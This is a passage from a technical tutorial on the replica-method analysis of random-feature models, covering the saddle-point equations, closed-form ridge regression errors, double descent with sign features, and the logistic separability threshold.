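The terms of Φ that contain products of overlaps and conjugates are also proportional to r for small r. Φ therefore vanishes at r = 0, as it must because Z⁰ = 1. Gerace and colleagues check this condition before taking the limit. If it failed, Φ/r would diverge.

### Lower the temperature

As β grows, the Gibbs measure narrows around ŵ with a variance proportional to 1/β, so V_s and V_w shrink like 1/β. The exponent in I has to keep pace with the term βλ‖w‖²/2, so all its other terms must also grow like β. These considerations fix the scalings, which Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) list in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*:

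V → V/β, V̂ → βV̂, q̂ → β²q̂, m̂ → βm̂, with q and m unchanged.

From here on all symbols stand for the rescaled quantities, which stay finite as β → ∞. Every exponent now has β as a prefactor, and both integrals reduce to minimisations. On the output side the result is a problem with a single variable,

η(y, ω) = the x that minimises ℓ(y, x) + (x − ω)²/(2V).

On the weight side it is a problem with p variables but no data,

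U(w) = ½(λ + V̂_w)‖w‖² + ½V̂_s‖v‖² − (m̂_s θ + √q̂_s ξ)·v − √q̂_w ζ·w.

Collecting the terms gives the main result of the calculation. The minimum of the training objective per weight, H(ŵ)/p, tends to the stationary value of

(n/p) ⟨min over x of ℓ(y, x) + (x − ω)²/(2V)⟩ + (1/p) ⟨min over w of U(w)⟩ + (d/p) [m_s m̂_s + ½(V_s q̂_s − q_s V̂_s)] + ½(V_w q̂_w − q_w V̂_w)

with respect to the five overlaps and the five conjugates.

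### What the quantities mean

In the small problem for the weights, U(w) replaces the n examples with extra ridge penalties on w and v, a force of strength m̂_s that pulls v towards the teacher, and random forces of variance q̂_s and q̂_w. The random forces represent the label noise and the random variation from a finite sample.

ω has the same joint distribution with ν as the trained student's output on a new input. So ω acts as the prediction for an example left out of training, and η is the prediction for the same example after training has included it. Hu and Lu make the same comparison when they remove an example and put it back. V measures how far the student can move its output on one example to fit its label, and it is the "one further scalar" on which the change in the objective depends in their argument.

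For the squared loss, η = (ω + Vy)/(1 + V), so the error on a training example is

y − η = (y − ω)/(1 + V).

The mean squared error on the training set is then E/(1 + V)². Loureiro and colleagues therefore interpret V as setting the gap between training and test error. V is infinite for a student that interpolates the data.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m_s | alignment of the student's linear rule v with the teacher |
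| q_s, q_w | mean squared entry of v and of w |
| V_s, V_w | how far v and w shift in response to a small force |
| V | how far the output on one example shifts to fit its label |
| M, Q | covariance of the student's output with the teacher's signal, and variance of the student's output |
| m̂_s | strength of the pull of the data towards the teacher |
| q̂_s, q̂_w | variance of the random forces on v and w |
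| V̂_s, V̂_w | extra ridge penalty on v and w that the data supply |

### The saddle-point equations

Setting the derivatives to zero gives ten equations. Five of them come from the output problem and contain the loss. Let

h(y, ω) = (η(y, ω) − ω)/V,

which equals minus the slope of the loss at η, so it measures how hard an example pulls on the student's output. With angle brackets for the average over ν, ω and the label noise,

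V̂_s = (n/d) κ1² ⟨−∂h/∂ω⟩,

V̂_w = (n/p) κ*² ⟨−∂h/∂ω⟩,

q̂_s = (n/d) κ1² ⟨h²⟩,

q̂_w = (n/p) κ*² ⟨h²⟩,

m̂_s = (n/d) κ1 ⟨h·(ν − Mω/Q)⟩/(1 − M²/Q).

The bracket in the last line contains the part of the teacher's signal that the student's output does not already predict. If the pull of the examples is uncorrelated with that part, m̂_s is zero and the student learns nothing about the teacher. A different loss requires changing only η, and hence h. The squared loss gives the explicit η above, while the logistic loss requires solving a one-dimensional convex problem numerically for each pair of y and ω.

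The remaining five equations come from the weight problem. Because U(w) is quadratic, its minimiser is

w = A⁻¹b, with A = (λ + V̂_w) I + V̂_s FᵀF/p and b = √q̂_w ζ + Fᵀ(m̂_s θ + √q̂_s ξ)/√p.

Averaging over the random vectors gives traces of matrices built from FᵀF/p, for instance

V_w = (1/p) tr A⁻¹, V_s = (1/d) tr(A⁻¹FᵀF/p), m_s = m̂_s V_s.

A trace depends only on eigenvalues. The nonzero eigenvalues of FᵀF/p are those of the d × d matrix FFᵀ/p, so the whole influence of F on the overlaps comes from the distribution of the eigenvalues t of FFᵀ/p. Two averages over this distribution are enough,

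S = ⟨1/(t + z)⟩ and S₂ = ⟨1/(t + z)²⟩, with z = (λ + V̂_w)/V̂_s.

(Here z is a number and has nothing to do with the noise vector of the previous section.) S is the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue distribution, evaluated at −z, and S₂ is its derivative at the same point. In terms of these,

V_s = (1 − zS)/V̂_s,

V_w = [1 − (d/p)(1 − zS)]/(λ + V̂_w),

m_s = m̂_s (1 − zS)/V̂_s,

q_s = [(m̂_s² + q̂_s)(1 − 2zS + z²S₂) + q̂_w(S − zS₂)]/V̂_s²,

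q_w = q̂_w [1 − d/p + (d/p)z²S₂]/(λ + V̂_w)² + (d/p)(m̂_s² + q̂_s)(S − zS₂)/V̂_s².

When F has independent standard Gaussian entries, its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting distribution for matrices of this kind, and S has a closed form. With γ = d/p,

S = [√((z + 1 + γ)² − 4γ) − (z + 1 − γ)]/(2γz).

A different feature matrix changes only S, provided that it satisfies the balance conditions. The traces appear because we also assume that the teacher vector θ has no preferred direction relative to F, which is true when θ or F is drawn at random. If F were chosen with knowledge of θ, the alignment between θ and the eigenvectors of FFᵀ would also matter.

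The ten unknowns are less independent than they look. Both V̂_w/V̂_s and q̂_w/q̂_s equal b·d/p, where b = κ*²/κ1² is the nonlinearity ratio, and therefore

z = λ/V̂_s + b·d/p.

In the weight problem, z is the strength of the penalty on w relative to the stiffness that the data give to v. Even if λ is zero, z is at least b·d/p, which is 0.285 for sign features with p = 2d. The self-induced regularisation, which appeared in the previous section as a constant on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, enters the saddle-point equations as this lower limit.

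### From overlaps to errors

In terms of M and Q, the regression error of the previous section is

E = 1 + Q − 2M + Δ.

For a teacher of squared norm ρ, the 1 becomes ρ. Gerace and colleagues print ρ + Q − 2M, which is the error against the noiseless teacher, so Δ has to be added for a noisy label. The classification error becomes

E = arccos(M/√Q)/π.

Only the ratio M/√Q matters there, since multiplying all the student's weights by a positive constant changes no predicted sign.

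The same solution gives the training objective per example, H(ŵ)/n, which tends to

⟨ℓ(y, η(y, ω))⟩ + (λp/2n) q_w.

This is useful in practice, because a simulation produces the training objective along with the test error and can be compared with both.

### The unproved steps

Extending a formula from the integers to all real r is ambiguous in general, because adding a multiple of sin(πr) to any candidate leaves its values at the integers unchanged. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (2008) separates two difficulties. The first is uniqueness, for which Carlson's theorem gives a sufficient condition that the p-th root of |⟨Z^r⟩| grow no faster than e^(π|r|). The student satisfies this condition when βλ exceeds 2π. The squared and logistic losses are never negative, so Z is at most (2π/βλ)^(p/2), which is then below one, and |⟨Z^r⟩| is at most one for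 every r with a nonnegative real part.

The other difficulty is that the dependence on r can lose its smoothness in the infinite-size limit, even if the continuation is unique at every finite size. Suppose, for example, that most datasets have log Z = p, while a fraction e^(−p/2) of them have log Z = 2p. As p → ∞, (1/p) log⟨Z^r⟩ tends to the larger of r and 2r − ½, which has a kink at r = ½ that is absent at finite p. At every positive integer r the larger one is 2r − ½, so continuing from the integers to r = 0 gives a slope of 2. The correct slope, set by the typical datasets, is 1. The error is detectable here because the continued line equals −½ at r = 0 instead of zero, but a subtler change of behaviour could pass that check.

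The exchange of limits is closely connected, since the curve has no kink at finite p and taking r → 0 before p → ∞ would give the right slope. Papers that use the method acknowledge that they do not justify this step. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) calls the manipulation "a priori risky", and *Aspects of Statistical Physics in Computational Complexity* (2014) lists the exchange among the steps that must be postulated or proved separately. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) swaps expectations and limits freely for a related fitting problem, and comments that this is not the most problematic part of the method.

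The symmetric ansatz is usually the more serious worry, because in some problems the dominant stationary point is not symmetric across the copies. This is called replica symmetry breaking, and it matters for non-convex losses. The ansatz is always correct when the student is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it uses the true distributions of the teacher and the noise and makes the best possible use of the data. A ridge-penalised student is generally not Bayes-optimal, so the ansatz needs a different justification.

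Replica symmetry is justified here by convexity. With a convex loss, βH(w) has curvature at least βλ in every direction, so the Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds the variance of w along any direction by 1/(βλ). Two copies drawn for the same dataset therefore have an average squared distance of at most 2/(βλ) per weight. As β grows, all copies converge to the same ŵ, and the differences in distance between pairs vanish. With a non-convex loss, the copies might settle in different valleys of the training objective, and two copies in the same valley would overlap more than two in different valleys.

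*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) argues that a convex loss and penalty give Φ a unique saddle point. Relabelling the copies turns one saddle point into another, so a unique one must be symmetric. The closest rigorous result is by Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020), who show in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* that overlaps between copies concentrate on fixed values for a broad class of log-concave densities. Their theorem covers fluctuations between copies and between datasets, and they name convex loss minimisation as an application. But it assumes bounded variables, and the student's weights can take any value, so it supports the ansatz here without quite proving it.

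For the Gaussian model, these three gaps no longer leave the final equations in doubt, because Loureiro and colleagues prove, without using replicas, that equations of the same form have a unique solution and give the training and test errors for convex losses. Replicated Gaussian equivalence, however, is an assumption about the link between the nonlinear features and the Gaussian ones, so a proof about the Gaussian model cannot establish it. Hu and Lu's theorem justifies it for some activation functions, but not for the sign features in most of the examples that Gerace and colleagues compute.

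## Third step: solve the equations, with ridge regression worked in numbers

For a general loss, the ten saddle-point equations must be solved numerically. With the squared loss, a linear teacher and a Gaussian feature matrix, they reduce to one equation in one unknown. Without a penalty, that equation has a closed-form solution, and a pocket calculator is enough to compute the predicted test error.

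### The averages for the squared loss

The five equations that contain the loss need three averages of the pull of an example on the student's output, which for the squared loss is (y − ω)/(1 + V). Its slope in ω is the constant −1/(1 + V), and its mean square is E/(1 + V)². In the equation for m̂_s, the average works out to (1 − M²/Q)/(1 + V), and the numerator cancels the denominator that was already there. This gives the ridge equations of Gerace and colleagues:

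V̂_s = (n/d) κ1²/(1 + V),

V̂_w = (n/p) κ*²/(1 + V),

q̂_s = (n/d) κ1² E/(1 + V)²,

q̂_w = (n/p) κ*² E/(1 + V)²,

m̂_s = (n/d) κ1/(1 + V).

V̂_s and V̂_w depend only on V, and V_s and V_w depend only on V̂_s and V̂_w. The equations for the V's can therefore be solved on their own, and they don't involve the teacher or the noise Δ. This makes sense for ridge regression because ŵ is a linear function of the labels, so how far an output moves when one label changes depends on the features and the penalty, but not on the labels.

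The overlap with the teacher follows directly. Since m̂_s/V̂_s = 1/κ1, the equation m_s = m̂_s(1 − zS)/V̂_s becomes

M = κ1 m_s = 1 − zS,

which is the average of t/(t + z) over the eigenvalues t of FFᵀ/p. M lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the teacher's rule the student has picked up. After M, only E remains, and it solves a linear equation.

### One equation for one unknown

For a Gaussian F, the closed form of S is the root of a quadratic equation, which is simpler in terms of M:

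zM = (1 − M)(1 − (d/p)M).

Next, put the expressions for V_s and V_w into V = κ1²V_s + κ*²V_w. The result is

V/(1 + V) = (d/n)[M + (b/z)(1 − (d/p)M)],

and the quadratic equation turns the second term in the bracket into bM/(1 − M). With the abbreviation

u = M + bM/(1 − M),

this becomes V/(1 + V) = (d/n)u, or 1/(1 + V) = 1 − (d/n)u. The last ingredient is the definition z = λ/V̂_s + b·d/p. Eliminating z and V from it leaves

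λ = κ1² · [(1 − M)/M] · (n/d − u) · (1 − (d/p)u).

Everything in this equation is known except M. (In this section u is a number and has nothing to do with the argument of σ. Similarly, h will stand for a particular value of M and not for the pull of an example.)

To go back from u to M, solve M² − (1 + b + u)M + u = 0 and take the smaller root, since the larger one exceeds 1 whenever b is positive:

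M = H(u) = [(1 + b + u) − √((1 + b + u)² − 4u)]/2.

H rises from 0 at u = 0 towards 1 as u grows. A larger nonlinearity ratio b makes it rise more slowly.

### A budget shared between signal and memorisation

A different derivation of the same equations gives a useful interpretation of u. *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) decomposes the kernel of the limit p → ∞ into independent patterns, or modes, each with an eigenvalue Λ that measures how strongly the kernel weights it. The student captures a fraction Λ/(Λ + g) of each mode, called the mode's learnability. The constant g is the same for every mode and shrinks as n or p grows. The learnabilities sum to at most the smaller of n and p, and to exactly that when the penalty is zero. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how this total is divided among the modes.

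Here the kernel has d linear modes, each with eigenvalue Λ = κ1²/d, and a very large number of nonlinear modes, whose tiny eigenvalues add up to κ*². Each linear mode has learnability M. Each nonlinear mode has learnability close to zero, but together the nonlinear learnabilities sum to d·bM/(1 − M). The sum over all modes is d·u.

For sign features with n = 2d, no penalty and p above n, the budget is 2d and M = 0.696. The linear modes use 0.696d and the nonlinear modes use 1.304d, so almost two thirds of the budget goes into directions that contain no information about a linear teacher. This is the drawback of self-induced regularisation, but the nonlinear modes also absorb label noise that would otherwise distort the student's linear rule.

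### Solving the equations with a positive penalty

For ridge regression with λ > 0, bisection is the safest method. As M rises from 0 to H(min(n, p)/d), the right-hand side of the equation for λ falls steadily from infinity to zero, so the equation has exactly one solution in that interval. Halving the interval forty times gives M to about twelve digits.

Other losses have no such shortcut, and the usual method is to iterate all ten equations:

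1. Guess values for V, Q and M, with V positive and M² below Q.
2. Compute η for each pair of y and ω, average over y and ω, and obtain the five conjugates.
3. Insert them into the five equations with S and S₂, which gives new overlaps and hence new V, Q and M.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Step 2 takes most of the time. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021), which treats a related classification problem, solves the one-dimensional problem for 10⁴ to 10⁵ random draws and averages the results, stopping when the overlaps change by less than 10⁻⁵. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses numerical integration instead of random draws, with the same tolerance. The first of these papers also warns against formulas that divide by Q. For the equations here, the stable choice is to compute the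 slope of the pull from the curvature ℓ″ of the loss at η,

−∂h/∂ω = ℓ″/(1 + Vℓ″),

where h(y, ω) is again the pull. For the squared loss, ℓ″ = 1 and the slope is 1/(1 + V), as above.

If the iteration oscillates or diverges, damping helps. Each step then moves only part of the way,

new value = μ × (freshly computed value) + (1 − μ) × (old value),

with μ between 0 and 1. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that stronger damping slows convergence but makes it much more stable near sharp transitions, and also keeps variables such as variances positive at every step.

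The other standard remedy is to start from a good initial guess. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* handles small penalties by first solving at a larger λ and lowering it in stages. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) does the same for other parameters, moving in small steps and starting each run from the last solution.

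In ridge regression, the loop converges slowly near p = n. Each pass replaces V by (1 + V)(d/n)u, with u computed from the current V. At λ = 0 and p below n, u equals p/d whatever V is, so V becomes (1 + V)p/n. Each pass therefore multiplies the distance to the solution V = p/(n − p) by p/n, which halves it at p = n/2 but removes only 1% of it at p = 0.99n. At λ = 0 and p above n, V grows without limit. A small positive λ gives a finite solution, but convergence can still be slow. With sign features, n/d = 2, p = n and λ = 10⁻⁸, the solution is V ≈ 7,500, and each pass near it removes about 0.03% of the remaining distance.

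Damping would make this worse, because the ridge map never oscillates. A larger V makes the stiffnesses V̂_s and V̂_w smaller, which makes the next V larger, so successive values approach the solution from one side. Starting from the solution at a slightly larger λ puts the first value closer to the new solution, and iterating λV instead of V keeps the numbers finite when p exceeds n. The stopping rule should account for the convergence rate, because if each pass removes 1% of the remaining distance, a change of 10⁻⁵ means that the solution is still about 10⁻³ away.

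### From M to the test error

The remaining unknown is Q, the variance of the student's output. In the equations for q_s and q_w, the conjugates appear in the combinations

κ1² m̂_s²/V̂_s² = 1 and κ1² q̂_s/V̂_s² = (d/n)E,

together with q̂_w = b(d/p)q̂_s. Q is therefore a number that comes from the signal plus a multiple of E. The equations also contain S₂, which one gets by differentiating the quadratic equation for M with respect to z:

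S − zS₂ = −dM/dz = M²/(1 − (d/p)M²).

Substituting Q into E = 1 + Δ + Q − 2M and solving the linear equation for E gives, for every λ > 0,

E = [(1 − M)² + (d/p)bM² + Δ(1 − (d/p)M²)] / [1 − d²u²/(np) − M²(d/n + d/p − 2d²u/(np))].

The calculation for ridge regression therefore takes only one bisection and the evaluation of one fraction. Sign features with n = p = 2d provide a test case for a solver. For λ = 0.01, the solution is M ≈ 0.658 and V ≈ 7.14, and the error is 1.356 + 4.42Δ. For λ = 0.1, the error is 0.628 + 1.91Δ.

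The mean squared training error, E/(1 + V)², requires no extra work and is now (1 − (d/n)u)²E.

### No penalty and fewer features than samples

When λ goes to zero, one of the two factors n/d − u and 1 − (d/p)u must vanish. Since u starts from zero and neither factor can be negative, u stops at the smaller of n/d and p/d:

M = H(min(n, p)/d).

M therefore depends on p but not n below the interpolation threshold, and on n but not p above it. Once p exceeds n, extra features cannot improve the student's overlap with the teacher, because the number of examples, n, then limits it.

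For p below n, inserting u = p/d into the fraction for E makes the factor 1 − (d/p)M² cancel, which leaves

E = (1 − H(p/d) + Δ)/(1 − p/n).

The numerator is the student's error with unlimited data. Even the best combination of p features reproduces the teacher only partly, and 1 − H(p/d) is the variance of the part it misses. Δ is the noise in a new label. The missing part of the teacher acts as additional noise for the student.

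The denominator accounts for the error from estimating p weights from n examples, as in the formula Δ/(1 − p/n) for plain linear regression. Below the threshold, the student therefore behaves like an ordinary regression with noise 1 − H(p/d) + Δ instead of Δ. Fitting lowers the training error below this noise level by the same factor that it raises the test error above it. The mean squared training error is (1 − p/n)(1 − H(p/d) + Δ), which reaches zero at p = n, where the test error diverges.

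### No penalty and more features than samples

For p above n, write h = H(n/d). Now u = n/d, and the fraction becomes

E = (n/d)[(1 − h)² + (d/p)bh² + Δ(1 − (d/p)h²)] / [(1 − n/p)(n/d − h²)].

The kernel limit, p/n → ∞, is the simplest case:

E = [(1 − h)² + Δ]/(1 − (d/n)h²).

The student's linear rule contains a fraction h of the teacher's, so the missing part contributes (1 − h)² to the test error. In this limit the variance of the student's output is Q = h² + (d/n)h²E, where h² is the signal and (d/n)h²E is random error that the training labels introduce into the student's d linear coefficients. This error is proportional to d/n, the number of linear coefficients per training example, and to E, because any part of the labels that the student cannot predict acts as noise in training. Solving E = (1 − h)² + Δ + (d/n)h²E gives the formula, which has a denominator because E appears on both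 sides.

A finite width adds a noise term and an amplification factor. The term (d/p)bh² is the noise from the nonlinear part of the features, which grows with the size of the weights. More features spread the signal over more weights, so the noise averages out like d/p. The factor 1/(1 − n/p) is the amplification near the threshold, where a student with barely more than n weights has almost no choice of solution, and only an extreme combination of weights fits all n labels.

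The factor 1 − (d/p)h² next to Δ has no such direct meaning. It comes from putting all terms over a common denominator, and it disappears in an equivalent form of the result that Simon and colleagues derive for general kernels. In the present model it is

E = [(1 − h)² + Δ]/(1 − (d/n)h²) + [n/(p − n)]·(1 − h + Δ).

The first term is the error in the kernel limit. The second is the error added by finite width, and only this term depends on p. Going from p = 2n to p = 11n reduces it by a factor of ten. Without a penalty, the total error can therefore only fall as p increases beyond n, whatever the noise and the activation function. Simon and colleagues prove the same result for every kernel their theory covers.

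This form also gives the shape of the peak. The error is close to n(1 − h + Δ)/(n − p) just below the threshold and n(1 − h + Δ)/(p − n) just above it, so the peak is nearly symmetric close to p = n. Even without label noise, the error diverges there because 1 − h is positive whenever σ is nonlinear.

We can check this against plain linear regression by letting p go to infinity and then b go to zero, which removes the nonlinear part of the features. Then H(u) is the smaller of u and 1. For n above d, h = 1 and the kernel limit is Δ/(1 − d/n). For n below d, h = n/d and the kernel limit is 1 − n/d + Δ/(1 − n/d). These are the two formulas of Hastie and colleagues with d in place of p, since the student is now an ordinary regression on the d inputs.

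### The same formulas by other routes

Three derivations without replicas support these results. Mei and Montanari prove a formula for the ridgeless limit in terms of degree-five polynomials in a quantity χ. In the notation used here, χ = h − n/d when p > n, which is the negative of the share of the budget (per input dimension) that the nonlinear modes take. For sign features at n/d = 2 and p/d = 4, their formula gives 0.427 + 1.32Δ. Adding the noise Δ of the new label gives 0.427 + 2.32Δ, which matches the formulas above.

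Simon and colleagues start from known results on kernel regression and make a Gaussian assumption about the kernel's modes. They expected their theory to agree with Mei and Montanari's theorem but had not checked the algebra. Inserting the d linear modes and the many small nonlinear ones into their general formula gives exactly the equation for λ and the fraction for E derived here. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, uses random matrix theory to derive the ridgeless result for linear random projections, and Simon and colleagues recover his formulas as the penalty goes to zero.

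The standard approach is still to solve a small fixed-point problem first and then compute the error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies a random feature student trained on the outputs of another random feature model, and solves one such problem for each model. The solutions act as effective penalties, much like the constant g above. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), the rule that the smaller of n and p limits the error also holds when n and p grow like different powers of d, as long as both stay well away from integer powers of d.

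In the ridgeless limit, λ goes to zero last. A program that sets λ = 0 at finite size and computes the smallest weight vector that fits the data takes the limits in the opposite order. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the answer is the same, but their theorem does not cover this case. Their comparison with simulations uses a penalty of 10⁻⁸ instead of zero, for numerical stability.

### Sign features with two samples per input dimension

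Sign features have b = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571. With n/d = 2,

h = [3.571 − √(3.571² − 8)]/2 ≈ 0.6956.

At p = 5n, the kernel limit contributes 0.0927/0.758 = 0.122 and the finite width adds (1 − 0.6956)/4 = 0.076, so the total error is 0.198 when Δ = 0. The table gives the error for a range of widths. The last column gives the noise level Δ above which the trained student's error exceeds 1 + Δ, the error of always predicting zero.

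| p/n | M | Test error E | Better than predicting zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.279 | 0.961 + 1.33Δ | Δ < 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.478 | 1.044 + 2Δ | never |
| 0.9 | 0.665 | 3.35 + 10Δ | never |
| 1 | 0.696 | diverges | never |
| 1.1 | 0.696 | 3.17 + 11.3Δ | never |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.427 + 2.32Δ | Δ < 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.198 + 1.57Δ | Δ < 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.696 | 0.156 + 1.43Δ | Δ < 1.96 |
| ∞ | 0.696 | 0.122 + 1.32Δ | Δ < 2.75 |

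The first descent is barely visible. Without noise, the lowest error below the threshold is 0.961, near p = n/4, so a student with fewer features than samples can remove only 4% of the error of predicting zero. Between p ≈ 0.43n and p ≈ 1.35n, the student does worse than predicting zero, even with clean labels. By p ≈ 1.36n the error has fallen below 0.961, and it ends at about an eighth of that value.

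With enough noise the first descent vanishes altogether. For small p, H(p/d) is approximately p/(d(1 + b)), and the first few features reduce the error only if

n/d > (1 + b)(1 + Δ).

Here that requires Δ below 0.27. With noisier labels, the error rises from the first feature up to the peak, so the initial descent of the textbook U-shaped curve is missing. The error still falls beyond the interpolation threshold.

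The overlap with the teacher, M, rises from 0.279 to 0.696 as p increases to the threshold and then stays constant. A student with p = 1.1n has therefore learned as much of the teacher's rule as one with a million times as many features. The error still falls during the second descent, from infinity at the threshold to 0.122 + 1.32Δ, because the output of a wider student contains less random variation. A later section divides that variation into its sources.

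The choice of activation function changes these numbers only through b. At n/d = 2, the kernel limit is 0.122 + 1.32Δ for sign, 0.074 + 1.42Δ for ReLU and 0.011 + 1.73Δ for erf. The nearly linear erf features learn more of the teacher's rule (h is 0.92, compared with 0.70 for sign), so they have the lowest error on clean labels. They also let more label noise into the learned rule. When Δ exceeds about 0.27, sign features have lower error than erf features, even though their nonlinearity doesn't help them fit a linear teacher. A larger b has the same effect here as a larger ridge penalty, and whether adding an explicit penalty helps also depends on the noise.

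## Changing the loss or the feature matrix

A new loss, such as one for classification, changes only the five saddle-point equations that contain h(y, ω), the pull of an example on the student's output. A new feature matrix F, such as a structured projection, changes only the other five.

### Sign labels with the squared loss

In classification the label is y = sign(ν), the sign of the teacher's signal, with no added noise. A student can still train with the squared loss, treating ±1 as numbers to fit. The pull is (y − ω)/(1 + V), as in ridge regression, so V̂_s and V̂_w do not change. The other three equations need the average of yω. Since ω has covariance M with ν, and |ν| has mean √(2/π), this average is √(2/π)M. The result is

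m̂_s = (n/d) κ1 √(2/π)/(1 + V),

q̂_s = (n/d) κ1² (1 + Q − 2√(2/π)M)/(1 + V)²,

q̂_w = (n/p) κ*² (1 + Q − 2√(2/π)M)/(1 + V)².

In the appendix of the paper by Gerace and colleagues, the line for q̂_w has 2M/√π where the line for q̂_s has 2√(2/π)M. The 2M/√π is a misprint, because both lines contain the same average, ⟨(y − ω)²⟩.

There is no need to solve these equations afresh. Split the label into the part that is linear in the signal and a remainder,

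sign(ν) = √(2/π) ν + r.

The remainder r is uncorrelated with ν and has variance 1 − 2/π. The squared loss depends on the labels only through variances and covariances, so r acts exactly like independent label noise. Dividing by √(2/π) turns the problem into ridge regression on a linear teacher with noise

Δ = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571.

All the formulas of the last section then apply. They give M and the regression error E, and therefore Q = E − 1 − Δ + 2M. The rescaling cancels in the misclassification rate, arccos(M/√Q)/π.

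With sign features, three samples per input dimension and no penalty, the test error rate is 0.338 at p = n/2. It rises to 0.5 at p = n, where Q diverges and the student does no better than chance. It then falls to 0.281 at p = 2n and 0.150 in the kernel limit.

### The logistic loss

The usual loss for classification is the logistic loss, ℓ(y, x) = log(1 + e^(−yx)), which is small when the output x has the correct sign and is far from zero. Its one-dimensional problem has no explicit solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

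η = ω + V y/(1 + e^(yη)),

which Newton's method or bisection solves in a few steps. Suppose that an example has label +1, that the student would output ω = −1 without it, and that V = 10. Then η ≈ 1.24, so including the example in training moves its output to the correct side. The pull is h = y/(1 + e^(yη)), which never exceeds one in size. With the squared loss the pull grows in proportion to the error, and it also drags back outputs that are correct but larger than one.

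The averages over y and ω reduce to integrals over ω alone. Given ω, the signal ν is Gaussian with mean Mω/Q and variance s² = 1 − M²/Q, so the label is +1 with probability Φ(Mω/(Qs)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The equation for m̂_s becomes

m̂_s = (n/d) κ1 ⟨[h(+1, ω) − h(−1, ω)] φ(Mω/(Qs))⟩/s,

with φ the standard Gaussian density. Anyone implementing this from Gerace and colleagues should use the equations in their appendix, because the line for m̂_s in their main text contains a stray square.

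With sign features at n/d = 3, the logistic loss had lower test error than the squared loss, both at a penalty of 10⁻⁴ and at the best penalty for each width, except in a small region around the logistic loss's own peak. The reported error at the best penalty levels off at about 0.17 for the squared loss and 0.16 for the logistic loss as p/n grows. The closed form for the squared loss gives 0.168 at p = 10n and 0.150 as p/n → ∞, so 0.17 is the error at roughly ten features per sample. The logistic value is probably also a little above its limit.

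In the kernel limit, the student trained with squared loss is ridge regression on the inputs c with total penalty b + λ/κ1², where b is built in and λ is the explicit penalty. The best total penalty equals the noise-to-signal ratio Δ. For sign features and sign labels, b and Δ both equal π/2 − 1, so the best λ is zero.

### Why the logistic peak is not at p = n

The squared loss reaches zero on the training set only if all n outputs equal their labels, which takes n features. The training set is linearly separable if some weight vector puts every output on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss can then approach zero, because scaling up that vector shrinks every term toward zero. Separability imposes n inequalities instead of n equations, and fewer than n features can satisfy the inequalities.

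For random labels, counting gives the number of features that suffices. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered n points in p dimensions, no p of them linearly dependent, and counted the ways of labelling them that a hyperplane through the origin can produce. Call this number C(n, p). Add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one label for the new point. It extends to both exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, which removes one dimension from the problem. Hence

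C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1),

and the solution is 2 Σ (n−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to p − 1. Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable. It equals the probability of fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half at n = 2p. The transition sharpens as p grows. With 1,000 features, 1,900 random labels are separable with probability about 0.99, and 2,100 with probability about 0.015.

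Gerace and colleagues recover this limit when n/d goes to zero. With far fewer samples than input dimensions, the labels are effectively random for the student, and the peak is at p/n = 1/2. With more data per dimension, the features carry information about the labels, which makes a separating hyperplane easier to find and moves the threshold to smaller p/n.

The size of this shift follows from a criterion that Candès and Sur proved in 2020 for logistic labels and others extended to further rules, as *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) recounts. Let x₁ be the one direction in feature space that is correlated with the teacher's signal, scaled to unit variance, and let g be an independent standard Gaussian. Without an intercept, the data are separable in the limit if p/n exceeds

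min over t of ⟨max(g − t·y·x₁, 0)²⟩.

If the labels are independent of the features, the best t is zero and the minimum is ½, as in Cover's result. For random features, the correlation between x₁ and the signal is known. It is the square root of H(p/d), the fraction of the teacher's variance that p features can capture with unlimited data. Write R² for H(p/d) and define an angle α by sin α = Rt/√(1 + t²). In polar coordinates the average is

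(1 + t²)(π/2 − α − sin α cos α)/π.

Setting its derivative to zero gives R² = (π/2 − α) tan α, and at that point the average equals ½ − α/π. Setting this equal to p/n leaves one equation for the threshold:

H(p/d) = (πp/n)/tan(πp/n).

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so they cross once. At the crossing, the correlation between the student's output and the teacher's signal is cos(πp/n), so the misclassification rate is p/n. For sign features at n/d = 3, the threshold is p = 0.368n, so the error there is 0.368. The squared loss has an error of 0.341 at the same width, which accounts for the small region where Gerace and colleagues found that it does better.

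The criterion applies to Gaussian features, and the random features are not Gaussian. In *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) extend it to random features. They prove that the separability threshold and the error of the max-margin classifier, the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training examples, depend only on the covariances of the features with one another and with the labels. Their proof relies on the number of these nearest examples growing in proportion to n, so that no small group of them determines the result.

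Beyond the threshold, logistic regression also converges to the max-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero, which explains the shape of the curve. Just below the threshold, the trained weights are finite but very long. At the threshold, a single direction separates the training set, and it is determined by the examples that are hardest to separate. With more features, many directions separate the data, and choosing the one with the widest margin makes the student less sensitive to any single example, so the error falls again. In the saddle-point equations, the variance parameter V diverges as λ → 0 in the separable phase. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) uses this divergence to locate the transition for non-Gaussian inputs.

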